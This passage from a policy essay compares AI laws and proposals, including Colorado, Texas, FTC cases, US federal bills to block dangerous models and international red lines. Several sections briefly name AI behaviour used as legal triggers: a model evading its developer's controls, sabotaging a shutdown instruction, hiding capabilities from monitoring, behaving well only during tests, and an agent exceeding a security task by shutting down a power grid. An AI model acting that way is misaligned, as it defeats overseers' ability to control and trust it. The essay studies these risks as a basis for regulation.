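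An official can enforce a duty to publish and follow a plan without deciding how much risk is reasonable. If a developer promises to test every model's ability to help with biological weapons and then releases one untested, it has clearly broken its plan. But the developer writes the plan, and could write one that accepts a 5 percent chance that a model will help somebody cause a disaster. A developer that follows that plan may comply with SB 53, whereas a court could have found the same release unreasonable under SB 1047.

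A coalition of campaign groups objected to this arrangement in a letter to the US Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups regard transparency as useful but insufficient, and they ask for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Their criticism of SB 53 is fair, but it does not settle whether the government should write a list or a general standard.

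### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in how a system affected groups, intended or not. Companies also had to assess each system's impact every year and run a programme to manage its risks.

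The act drew immediate criticism for its broad scope and uncertainty about compliance, according to Byte Back (2026). Governor Jared Polis had signed it "despite expressing 'reservations'" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). The legislature postponed it to June 2026, and Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, so the duty of care never took effect.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. By the day the law takes effect, the attorney general must also write rules to clarify the disclosure duties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the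 Colorado AI Act*. The 2024 act left rulemaking optional.

Enforcement may start later than January. xAI, which is also challenging Minnesota's law, had sued to block the 2024 act. LawFuel reports that a court order suspending enforcement in that case also covers the new law. The suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI is to file once the state finishes its rules.

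### The Texas list

Texas began with a bill much like Colorado's. In December 2024 Representative Giovanni Capriglione proposed a duty of reasonable care for high-risk systems, but the next spring he replaced it with a much narrower bill. The resulting Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. In plain words, it prohibits:

- developing or deploying AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes;
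- developing or deploying AI with the sole intent of impairing somebody's constitutional rights;
- developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group;
- developing or distributing AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes, or intentionally offering a chatbot that poses as a child in sexual conversations;
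- social scoring by public bodies, if it leads to certain kinds of unfair or unlawful treatment;
- identifying people from biometric data, by public bodies and without consent, if this infringes their rights.

The Texas list is closed and takes a few minutes to read. The main uncertainty is intent, which a company usually knows better than the attorney general does. "Sole intent" is especially hard to prove. The seller of a nudification app could add a tool for removing backgrounds and argue that the app now has two purposes. The EU's ban would still apply to that seller, because it does not require nudification to be the app's only intended purpose.

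Only the Texas attorney general can bring a case under these prohibitions. After receiving a complaint, the office can demand information about the system, but it must give the company 60 days to correct the problem before suing. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A company that corrects the problem in time pays nothing, so a small number of court cases would be weak evidence of how well the list works.

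### A hiring tool that favours men

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants and gives a lower score to anyone with a gap in their employment history. The developer thought that gaps predicted poor performance. Among 500 men and 500 equally qualified women, the software selects 200 men and 120 women for interviews, because more of the women had taken time off to raise children. The selection rates are 40 and 24 percent, so women are selected at

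24 ÷ 40 = 0.6

of the men's rate. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of an adverse effect on a group. Nobody at either company wanted to exclude women.

The employer has probably not broken the Texas AI law. Under the statute, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent. The employer might not be liable even if it saw the figures and kept using the software. In a 1979 case on the US Constitution, the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Texas courts could adopt the same meaning, though an employer that ignored such figures for years would give the attorney general some evidence of intent.

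Under Colorado's 2024 act, the result would have depended on the employer's precautions. The risk was foreseeable because career gaps are a well-known source of unequal treatment, and a yearly assessment should have revealed the two selection rates. An employer that never did the assessment would probably have violated the act, while one that followed the act's procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. Either employer could also have argued that the difference was lawful because the job required continuous experience.

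Colorado's new law concentrates on what applicants are told. It requires notice, disclosure, record-keeping and a chance of human review, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*. The employer must disclose the software's role within 30 days of a decision, according to CFO Dive. An employer that did all this would comply with the law even if the software still selected fewer women.

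| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What the attorney general would have to show | Likely result for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Repealed before it took effect | Lack of reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | Violation if it never tested the software |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; enforcement suspended | Missing notice, explanation or human review | No violation if it makes the disclosures |
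| Texas | In force | Intent to discriminate unlawfully | No violation |

None of these laws lets the applicant sue. She can sue under the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers unintended discrimination by employers with at least 15 staff, unless the employer shows that its method is necessary for the job. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, but his order did not remove the right to sue privately. Her best protection in both states is therefore the open standard in the 1964 Act.

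But she has to know about the software before she can challenge it. Texas does not require private employers to disclose it, while Colorado's new law does. That disclosure might help her more than a duty of care that only an overworked attorney general could enforce. She might then have a claim against the developer too. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and deployers cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that liability depends on each party's share of the fault, and that the developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to.

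### The unfairness test and Rite Aid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has enforced a ban on unfair business practices since 1938. In 1994 Congress wrote a three-part test into the Federal Trade Commission Act. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The test is not limited to particular technologies, so it covered facial recognition without an amendment.

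In December 2023 the FTC applied it to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the agency's complaint, Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The software compared shoppers with a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them blurred or badly lit. When it reported a match, employees might follow the shopper, search her, order her to leave or call the police. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

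The FTC counted false accusations, searches and humiliation as substantial injury. Shoppers could not reasonably avoid these harms, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and told employees not to reveal it. The remaining part of the test weighed the injury against the benefits. Preventing theft is a benefit, but Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked how often it was wrong. One person's image produced more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 stores around the country. The complaint also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

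Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. It accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and any software developed from them. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether its conduct met the three-part test.

The open standard let the FTC act against a practice that no legislature had listed, but the FTC acted more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped. The share of harm that a standard prevents, p in the earlier formula, was close to zero for Rite Aid's own customers. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, before the ban was half over. The case may have deterred other shops, which is harder to measure.

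A company that the FTC accuses can fairly complain that "substantial injury" does not tell it what to do. The hotel group Wyndham made this argument after hackers stole its customers' data, and a federal appeals court rejected it in 2015. The judges thought it enough that Wyndham could have foreseen that its poor security might fail a comparison of costs and benefits. A criminal court applying the vagueness doctrine would have required a clearer standard. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general standard, but it can seek fines if the company later violates an order. A business therefore normally learns what the standard requires of it before it faces a penalty.

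The FTC's later treatment of Rytr, an AI writing assistant, shows how much the outcome depends on who applies the test. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr of unfairly offering a tool that could generate detailed fake reviews, and the company settled. In December 2025, after a change of president and commissioners, the agency applied the same statutory test and cancelled the order. It found that the complaint had not met the test and that the order burdened innovation.

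The FTC continued to look into AI under the new commissioners. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to supply information about how their companion chatbots affect children, though it did not accuse them of wrongdoing. A closed list would have made it harder for the commissioners to change their minds about whether a practice was prohibited, but it could not have forced them to bring cases.

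### Drafting, lobbying and the right to sue

California, New York and Colorado all gave up an open standard before anyone had to obey it, so their decisions are poor evidence that the standards were unworkable. The reasons were partly political. Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed her changes after lobbying by the technology industry. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) connects Colorado's repeal to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor.

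SB 53 helps to distinguish the companies' dislike of vagueness from their dislike of being regulated. Its definition of catastrophic risk has many vague terms, including "foreseeable and material" and "meaningful human oversight", but it became law and New York copied it. The main provision of SB 1047 missing from SB 53 is the ban on release. If developers had objected chiefly to vagueness, they should have asked for a clearer ban, but SB 53 contains none. xAI's lawsuits also suggest that vagueness is not the chief objection, because the company has challenged both Colorado's open standard and Minnesota's much more specific prohibition.

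Uncertainty was still a problem for employers in Colorado, and CFO Dive reports that xAI objected particularly to the duty of reasonable care. We can say only that the drafting gave opponents a good argument, and that lobbying and federal pressure affected how much that argument mattered.

Who may sue can matter more than whether a law uses an open standard or a list. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, and it lets the people affected sue. Texas passed a fairly similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general. Facebook users in Illinois sued over face scans in 2015 and won a $650 million settlement. Texas did not bring its first case until 2022, although it then obtained $1.4 billion from Facebook's owner, Meta. The wording of the two laws differs much too little to explain the difference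 in timing.

SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the Colorado and Texas AI laws all leave enforcement to a single state office. New York's law expressly gives private plaintiffs no right to sue, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The lack of private lawsuits is a particular problem for an open standard. Negligence law became more definite because injured people brought thousands of cases and judges published their reasons. A standard that one office enforces, mostly through settlements, may stay vague for decades. But private lawsuits also expose companies to many different plaintiffs' ideas of what is reasonable.

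### The federal power to block a model

Congress is now debating when the government may stop a dangerous model, rather than whether it should be able to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills under consideration in early December 2026, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

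Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Trahan has since revised it, but the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how a closed list could control an emergency power. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53 and uses the same thresholds for a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or one of four kinds of crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

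Suppose that hospitals use a model to recommend doses of a common drug, and an error kills 200 patients in a month. The model has not helped with a weapon or evaded control, and an honest mistake is not murder or assault. The deaths may not count as a single incident either. The Secretary could not use this power to stop the model, though other regulators might act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft did not require the harm to come from one incident. Removing that requirement would not fix the gap in the list, however. SB 1047's residual clause might have covered the deaths.

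The July text has vague parts too. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Any risk that exists is present in some sense, so the Secretary could argue that a risk meets this definition even if the harm may be years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" pointless. The bill also sets an open standard for the independent organisations that would assess the largest developers: a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the last part of the FTC's unfairness test, but the benefits and harms being weighed are much larger.

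The procedure would limit the damage from a mistaken order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could then go to court. A developer that defied an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for a single violation that lasted through a 45-day order. Wilful violations would be crimes, which makes the uncertainty about "imminent" more serious, although each order would have to describe its restrictions.

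The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is broader. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes an emergency power over models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". On its own, that phrase would cover the hospital deaths. Hashim and colleagues report that models would also have to meet government safety standards, and that the Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

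Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. As with other licences, a vague test would do less harm here than in a criminal law, but harmless models would be delayed. If the law lets developers go ahead after a deadline, a slow regulator could also allow models to be released without approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of another proposal, arguing that its compulsory evaluation would bind developers only as far as the evaluator could keep up.

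Other drafts combine lists and standards differently. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The AI Kill Switch Act relies more on a list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the incidents it covers include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and hiding a capability from monitoring. The hospital deaths would easily meet the 10-death threshold. The government could respond to a covered incident by slowing the model down or shutting it off.

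Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill with a shorter list. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. On that description, help with a chemical or nuclear weapon would not be grounds for blocking a model, although the FRONTIER Act's list includes it.

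Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies", but Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. A short list serves the legitimate aim of protecting developers from arbitrary orders. But an emergency power exists largely for dangers that nobody has had time to study, so leaving out even well-known weapons seems a large sacrifice for that protection.

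The SAFE AI Act has a different weakness, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not apply for 18 months. During that time, the Secretary might have to decide what counts as a serious and immediate danger without the safety standards meant to guide the decision.

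## Proposals for international red lines on AI

The American bills would let one government keep a dangerous model off its own market. The model might still be available in another country, and an attack planned with it could cross borders. Some researchers and former officials therefore want governments to agree on things that nobody may do with AI, or that no AI system may do, anywhere. AI policy specialists call these prohibitions red lines.

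The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. The individual signatories include the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former OPCW head Ahmet Üzümcü, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Scott Wiener, who introduced California's SB 1047. Eleven signatories are former heads of state or ministers, but their signatures do not bind any government.

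### A campaign without a fixed list

The campaign asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" with strong enforcement. It wants any later treaty to include a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent oversight body.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* leaves the definition of red lines to talks between scientists and diplomats. Its organisers offer examples, but the call does not endorse any particular one. This probably made signatures easier to collect, because people worried about autonomous weapons and people worried about children's safety can support the same text. But governments can also support it without accepting any prohibition.

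Some of the examples concern what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance or social scoring, and letting it pass for a human. Others concern what a system can do, including copying itself without permission, helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or continuing to run after people have lost control of it.

Some of the examples are clearer than others. Nuclear launch authority is fairly clear, and the United States and China have already agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. But the same example also covers other "critical command-and-control decisions", and that part is harder to apply. If a president receives a warning, generated by software from radar signals, that missiles will land in six minutes, a person still gives the order, but the software may in effect have made the decision.

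Another proposed red line would ban systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A manager might approve a month of experiments by AI agents, and in the second week the agents might discover a better training method and apply it to their successor. The company would say the manager had authorised this, but a regulator could reply that nobody had authorised that particular improvement.

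The organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months. They report that the same six subjects came up each time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. The same campaign convened all the workshops, although the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes the subjects as having emerged independently. It is also much easier to agree that cyberattacks belong on the agenda than to agree on which cyber tools nobody may release.

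The campaign's timetable is more modest than its main demand. For the end of 2026 it envisages either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes some red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers from willing countries that launches negotiations. Either would only begin work on a binding list. By the middle of the year, ten months into the campaign and with about five left, the organisers had been in contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and political leaders had made supportive remarks, but governments had not reached an agreement.

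### The Athens Roundtable

One of the six workshops took place at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law that met in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports what 76 experts from 16 countries discussed there in private. It groups their ideas into seven domains. Five cover the campaign's six subjects, one covers AI control of critical infrastructure, and one covers human rights and justice.

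Not all participants endorsed the red lines in the report. Some are quite definite, such as requiring a person to confirm every lethal attack or forbidding AI to decide criminal sentences. Others would need a great deal of interpretation, such as a ban on releasing any system that can shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of its users.

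Several of the proposed red lines would also prohibit harmless conduct. Under one, publicly available systems must not be able to generate child sexual abuse material at all. An image editor whose filter fails once in 10,000 attempts might satisfy the EU's safeguards test and still cross this red line. Many people would accept that strictness for such material.

A rule that AI must not give any information that "can assist" in making chemical weapons is harder to defend, because telling someone which cleaning products release chlorine could help a poisoner but also helps a cleaner avoid an accident. Another red line would forbid AI from carrying out actions on a power grid without human involvement, though it could still recommend them. Some faults, however, need a response within seconds.

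According to The Future Society, the participants recognised that it would be hard to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm, or that a human supervisor was doing more than approving whatever the system proposed. They also saw that any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary because AI already helps to improve AI, and that a model might behave well during tests and pursue other goals afterwards.

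Most participants preferred gradual progress to waiting for an ambitious treaty. Governments could put red lines into purchasing contracts, rules for particular industries, and model laws that other countries adapt. Several participants wanted courts to apply existing treaties on weapons of mass destruction to AI. That seems promising for chemical weapons, because the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion already covers poisons designed by an AI system.

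The Future Society also argues that nobody can list every unacceptable outcome of general-purpose AI in advance, so incident reports should be used to identify where new red lines are needed. This is a strong argument against closing the list permanently, especially coming from supporters of red lines. But some new prohibitions would then come only after an accident or a near miss, which may be tolerable for a new kind of fraud but not for an engineered pandemic.

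### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Negotiators would find it easier to agree on red lines if many countries already prohibited the same things. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for shared prohibitions in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. None of the twenty hosts a developer of the most advanced models, so the United States and China are not in the sample.

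Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They kept 101 documents that dealt with general-purpose AI and classified each relevant provision by what it required, whom it applied to and its legal force. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. The study leaves out defence and national security, so it cannot show what governments have decided about autonomous weapons.

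Ten of the twenty had no binding provision of any kind on general-purpose AI in force, so at most ten had a binding prohibition of their own. France and Germany are among the ten without a binding provision because their binding rules come from the EU.

Counting guidance and bills as well as laws, Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, which they sorted by target.

| What the prohibition targets | Number | When officials can enforce it | Who usually has to comply |
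|---|---|---|---|
| A use | 90 | When somebody uses the system that way | The user or deployer |
| A capability | 24 | Before release, by testing | The developer |
| An outcome | 13 | After the harm | Whoever is liable for it |

About half of the prohibitions on uses were in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None of the 127 prohibitions defined a capability level at which it took effect. Only one concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive cyber capabilities. The international debate concentrates on such dangers, so negotiators would have little national law to copy.

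Even when countries address the same danger, they do it differently, so a company could meet one standard and fail another. On loss of control, ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about an off switch and limits on self-replication, while India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions. The EU's code of practice sets out when developers should not proceed.

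Conversely, the campaign's six subjects cover only 43 percent of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found. Eight of the EU's prohibitions, including those on scraping facial images and live biometric identification, fall outside the six subjects, although the campaign gives mass surveillance as an example of a red line.

The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the figures do not represent the whole world. One of the five authors works for The Future Society. A count of provisions is also a poor measure of their importance. But provisions on uses outnumber those on capabilities by almost four to one, and many would have to be misclassified to reverse that.

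### Banning a use and banning a capability

Suppose a model can find weaknesses in hospital software and write programs to exploit them. A ban on using AI to attack hospitals applies to the attacker, and a security firm that uses the same model to repair the weaknesses does not violate it. Police can act once the attacker makes an attempt, but by then patients may have died, and he may live in a country that will not extradite him.

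A ban on releasing any model with this ability applies to the developer instead, and a regulator can enforce it before an attack occurs. To do so, the regulator needs access to the model, a reliable test for the ability and the power to stop the release. The ban also prevents the security firm from using the model.

The difference is not absolute, since the EU's list restricts the sale of many AI systems as well as their use. But a treaty that listed only uses would do little about a model whose first serious misuse could kill thousands of people.

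National governments have practical reasons to prefer banning uses. As Schwab and colleagues point out, a country with no leading AI developer can more easily enforce its laws against the companies and people who use AI on its territory. Its criminal law probably covers the underlying conduct already, so legislators only have to extend it. The 90 prohibitions on uses are therefore weak evidence that use is the better target, because they reflect what was convenient to enact.

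A ban on AI capabilities requires a way to measure them, which is difficult. Participants at the Athens Roundtable suggested "uplift studies", which compare people working alone with people who have an AI system's help. Suppose 4 of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with ordinary internet access, while 12 of another 100 complete it with an AI model. The model triples the success rate but raises it by only 8 percentage points. A treaty would therefore ban this model if the threshold were a tripling of the success rate, but not if it were a rise of 10 percentage points.

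The sample is also small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly

8 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) × 100 ≈ 8 ± 7 points,

so the true effect could be close to nothing or about 15 points. The developer and the regulator could both cite the same study.

Most governments in the sample could not act on a clear test result either. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven of the jurisdictions had a body for evaluating AI, but only the European AI Office had powers to act on its findings. They argue that countries could close this gap now, before anyone agrees on which capabilities to ban. This seems right, since a list of banned capabilities would achieve little in a country where evaluators can only publish their results.

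### A treaty of general duties

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, does not list prohibited uses or capabilities. It requires the states that join to ensure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and manage the risks. Each state must also decide for itself whether certain uses call for a ban or moratorium. The convention does not cover national defence.

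Under such a general duty, two states could reach opposite conclusions about live face recognition and both comply. A company can't learn from the convention what it may sell, so it has to check each country's law. Schwab and colleagues note that the convention covers AI in general and does not address loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. Eight jurisdictions in their sample negotiated or signed it, but doing so gave them no duty specific to general-purpose models.

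### A general ban with numerical limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most precise and most restrictive proposal, a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such systems likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, but the drafters accept that neither currently has the will to sign it.

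The first article of one proposal bans the development of superintelligence by any means. The second defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is an open standard, and nobody could safely test a system against it.

The draft therefore adds limits that inspectors can measure. It bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Anyone who exceeds these limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to build superintelligence, which the general ban prohibits. A government accused of a breach could not easily defend itself by arguing about what the model would have been able to do.

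A limit on hardware supports the limit on training. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At full speed, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so reaching the lower threshold would take

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week.

Reaching the upper threshold would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. Someone with an unmonitored set of chips could therefore break the rules only very slowly.

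Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their substitute is a limit on computing power, which can be measured. They compare this limit to a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a number that avoided arguments about vaguer words.

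The substitute makes errors in both directions. The limit would prohibit large models that are harmless, though the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine. It is also low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. At the same time, better methods let developers achieve the same result with less computing, and the drafters cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would then need

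10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³

after three years, which is under the limit.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which the drafters admit is normally a bad idea. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. By comparison, the EU took eleven months to ban nudification after the Grok episode. However, the United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so either could block a stricter limit that would hurt its own companies.

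As in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the general ban does not depend on the list, so building superintelligence with permitted amounts of computing would still violate the ban. But exceeding a limit in this draft is itself a breach, so a badly chosen limit would do more damage than a badly chosen entry in the Convention's schedules.

### Military AI and existing duties

Numerical limits would be hard to apply to military AI, because a targeting system may be small and secret. A standing forum may be more suitable, with officials meeting regularly to exchange information about accidents and revise their understandings as the technology changes. Armed forces may be more willing to discuss a system than to accept a permanent ban on it while a rival is developing a similar one. A forum could also work out what "meaningful human control" requires for each new kind of weapon, which a treaty drafted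 today could not do.

The weakness of a forum is that talks can continue indefinitely. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014, under rules that require consensus, and after ten years they had no treaty. The Future Society records that some participants at the Athens Roundtable feared further stalemate in the UN process, although others regarded it as the main place to pursue these red lines. States could also combine a forum with a short treaty. They could ban AI control of nuclear launches now, since two of the main nuclear powers already accept the principle, and leave battlefield systems to the forum.

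Another view is that states already have a duty to act, even without a new agreement, because human rights law obliges them to protect life. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived nearby, after an expert report had warned of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible in 2004 and ruled that the right to life requires states to regulate dangerous activities. That duty presumably extends to AI models that could help somebody start a pandemic. The Future Society reports interest in using litigation and the committees that oversee human rights treaties to apply existing duties to AI.

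This argument is partly persuasive, because a government that knows of a serious risk to life and does nothing would have difficulty defending itself. But the duty to regulate leaves governments a wide choice of means, so it would not produce a common list of red lines. Courts also tend to hear such cases after people have died. If the victims live in a different country from the developer, a court might find that the developer's government owed them no duty.

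None of the proposals discussed here is modelled on the Kampala definition of aggression. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines, the ozone layer and the high seas, while Scher and colleagues rely on arms control agreements such as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. These models suit efforts to restrain states and inspect equipment, but they leave open which individuals should answer for crossing a red line. The campaign expects national governments to impose "severe penalties", but does not specify whether these would fall on a company, its chief executive or the engineer who started the training run. The Kampala definition settles that question for aggression by limiting the crime to people who control or direct what a state does.

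## An AI prohibition drafted on the Kampala model and tested on six uses

Seeing how the Kampala design would work for AI requires drafting a law on that pattern and applying it to particular cases. The three drafts below are illustrations, not existing proposals. Each would create a crime that states agree on by treaty and try in their own courts.

Draft A follows the Kampala definition most closely:

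1. A prohibited use of AI is the use of an AI system against people's lives, liberty, property or political freedom, without their consent and without a justification in international law.
2. Only the following acts are prohibited uses:
   - (a) scoring people's behaviour, by a public authority, in order to restrict their rights or services;
   - (b) attacking a system that supplies the public with electricity, water or medical care;
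   - (c) killing a person whom no human being decided to attack;
   - (d) trying to change people's political opinions while hiding the attempt from them;
   - (e) making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
3. A prohibited use is a crime only if its character, gravity and scale make it manifestly serious.

The word "only" in the second paragraph closes the list, which avoids the dispute over Article 8 bis. A listed act must also satisfy the general definition.

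Draft B is the same except that the list ends with (f), "any other use of AI of similar character and gravity". Draft C is one sentence: "Nobody may use AI in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of serious harm."

The drafts all omit the Kampala requirement that the offender direct a state's political or military action. That requirement would exempt nearly everyone who might misuse AI, including a criminal working alone with a downloaded model.

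### The six uses

- A ministry scores every resident by their unpaid bills and online posts, and bars people with low scores from taking trains.
- A criminal orders an AI agent to break into a power grid. Two million people lose electricity for three days in winter, and some of them die.
- An army drone on patrol picks out a truck and destroys it, killing four people. Nobody approved the strike.
- A company instructs its chatbot to argue discreetly against its users' views on an economic policy.
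- Thousands of AI agents that buy supplies and manage cash for small firms react to the same rumour and empty a bank.
- A safety team tests a model for dangerous behaviour, for example by asking it to attack a simulated power grid.

The table gives the likely verdict, how certain a lawyer could be beforehand, and who in effect decides. "Drafters" means the wording settles the case, and "court" means a judge has a real choice.

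| Use | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State social scoring | Probably a crime; medium; court | Same as A | Probably a crime; low; court |
| Attack on a power grid | A crime; high; drafters | Same as A | A crime; high; court, but with little choice |
| Lethal strike | Depends on whether the target was lawful; low; court | Same as A | Depends on how often the drone makes mistakes; low; court |
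| Covert persuasion | Depends on the threshold; low; court | Same as A | Probably not a crime; low; court |
| Bank run | Not a crime; high; drafters | Probably not a crime; medium; court | The agents' developer may be guilty; low; court |
| Testing | Probably not a crime; medium; court | Same as A | Not a crime if the team is careful; medium; court |

The attack on the grid is an easy case under every draft, so an open standard can give quite certain results when the facts are plain. The case is harder if nobody ordered the attack. Suppose a security firm tells an agent to look for weaknesses in the firm's own network, and the agent then shuts down the grid. The firm did not use AI against anybody, so Drafts A and B probably do not apply. Draft C could still apply if the firm gave the agent too much access and nobody was watching it.

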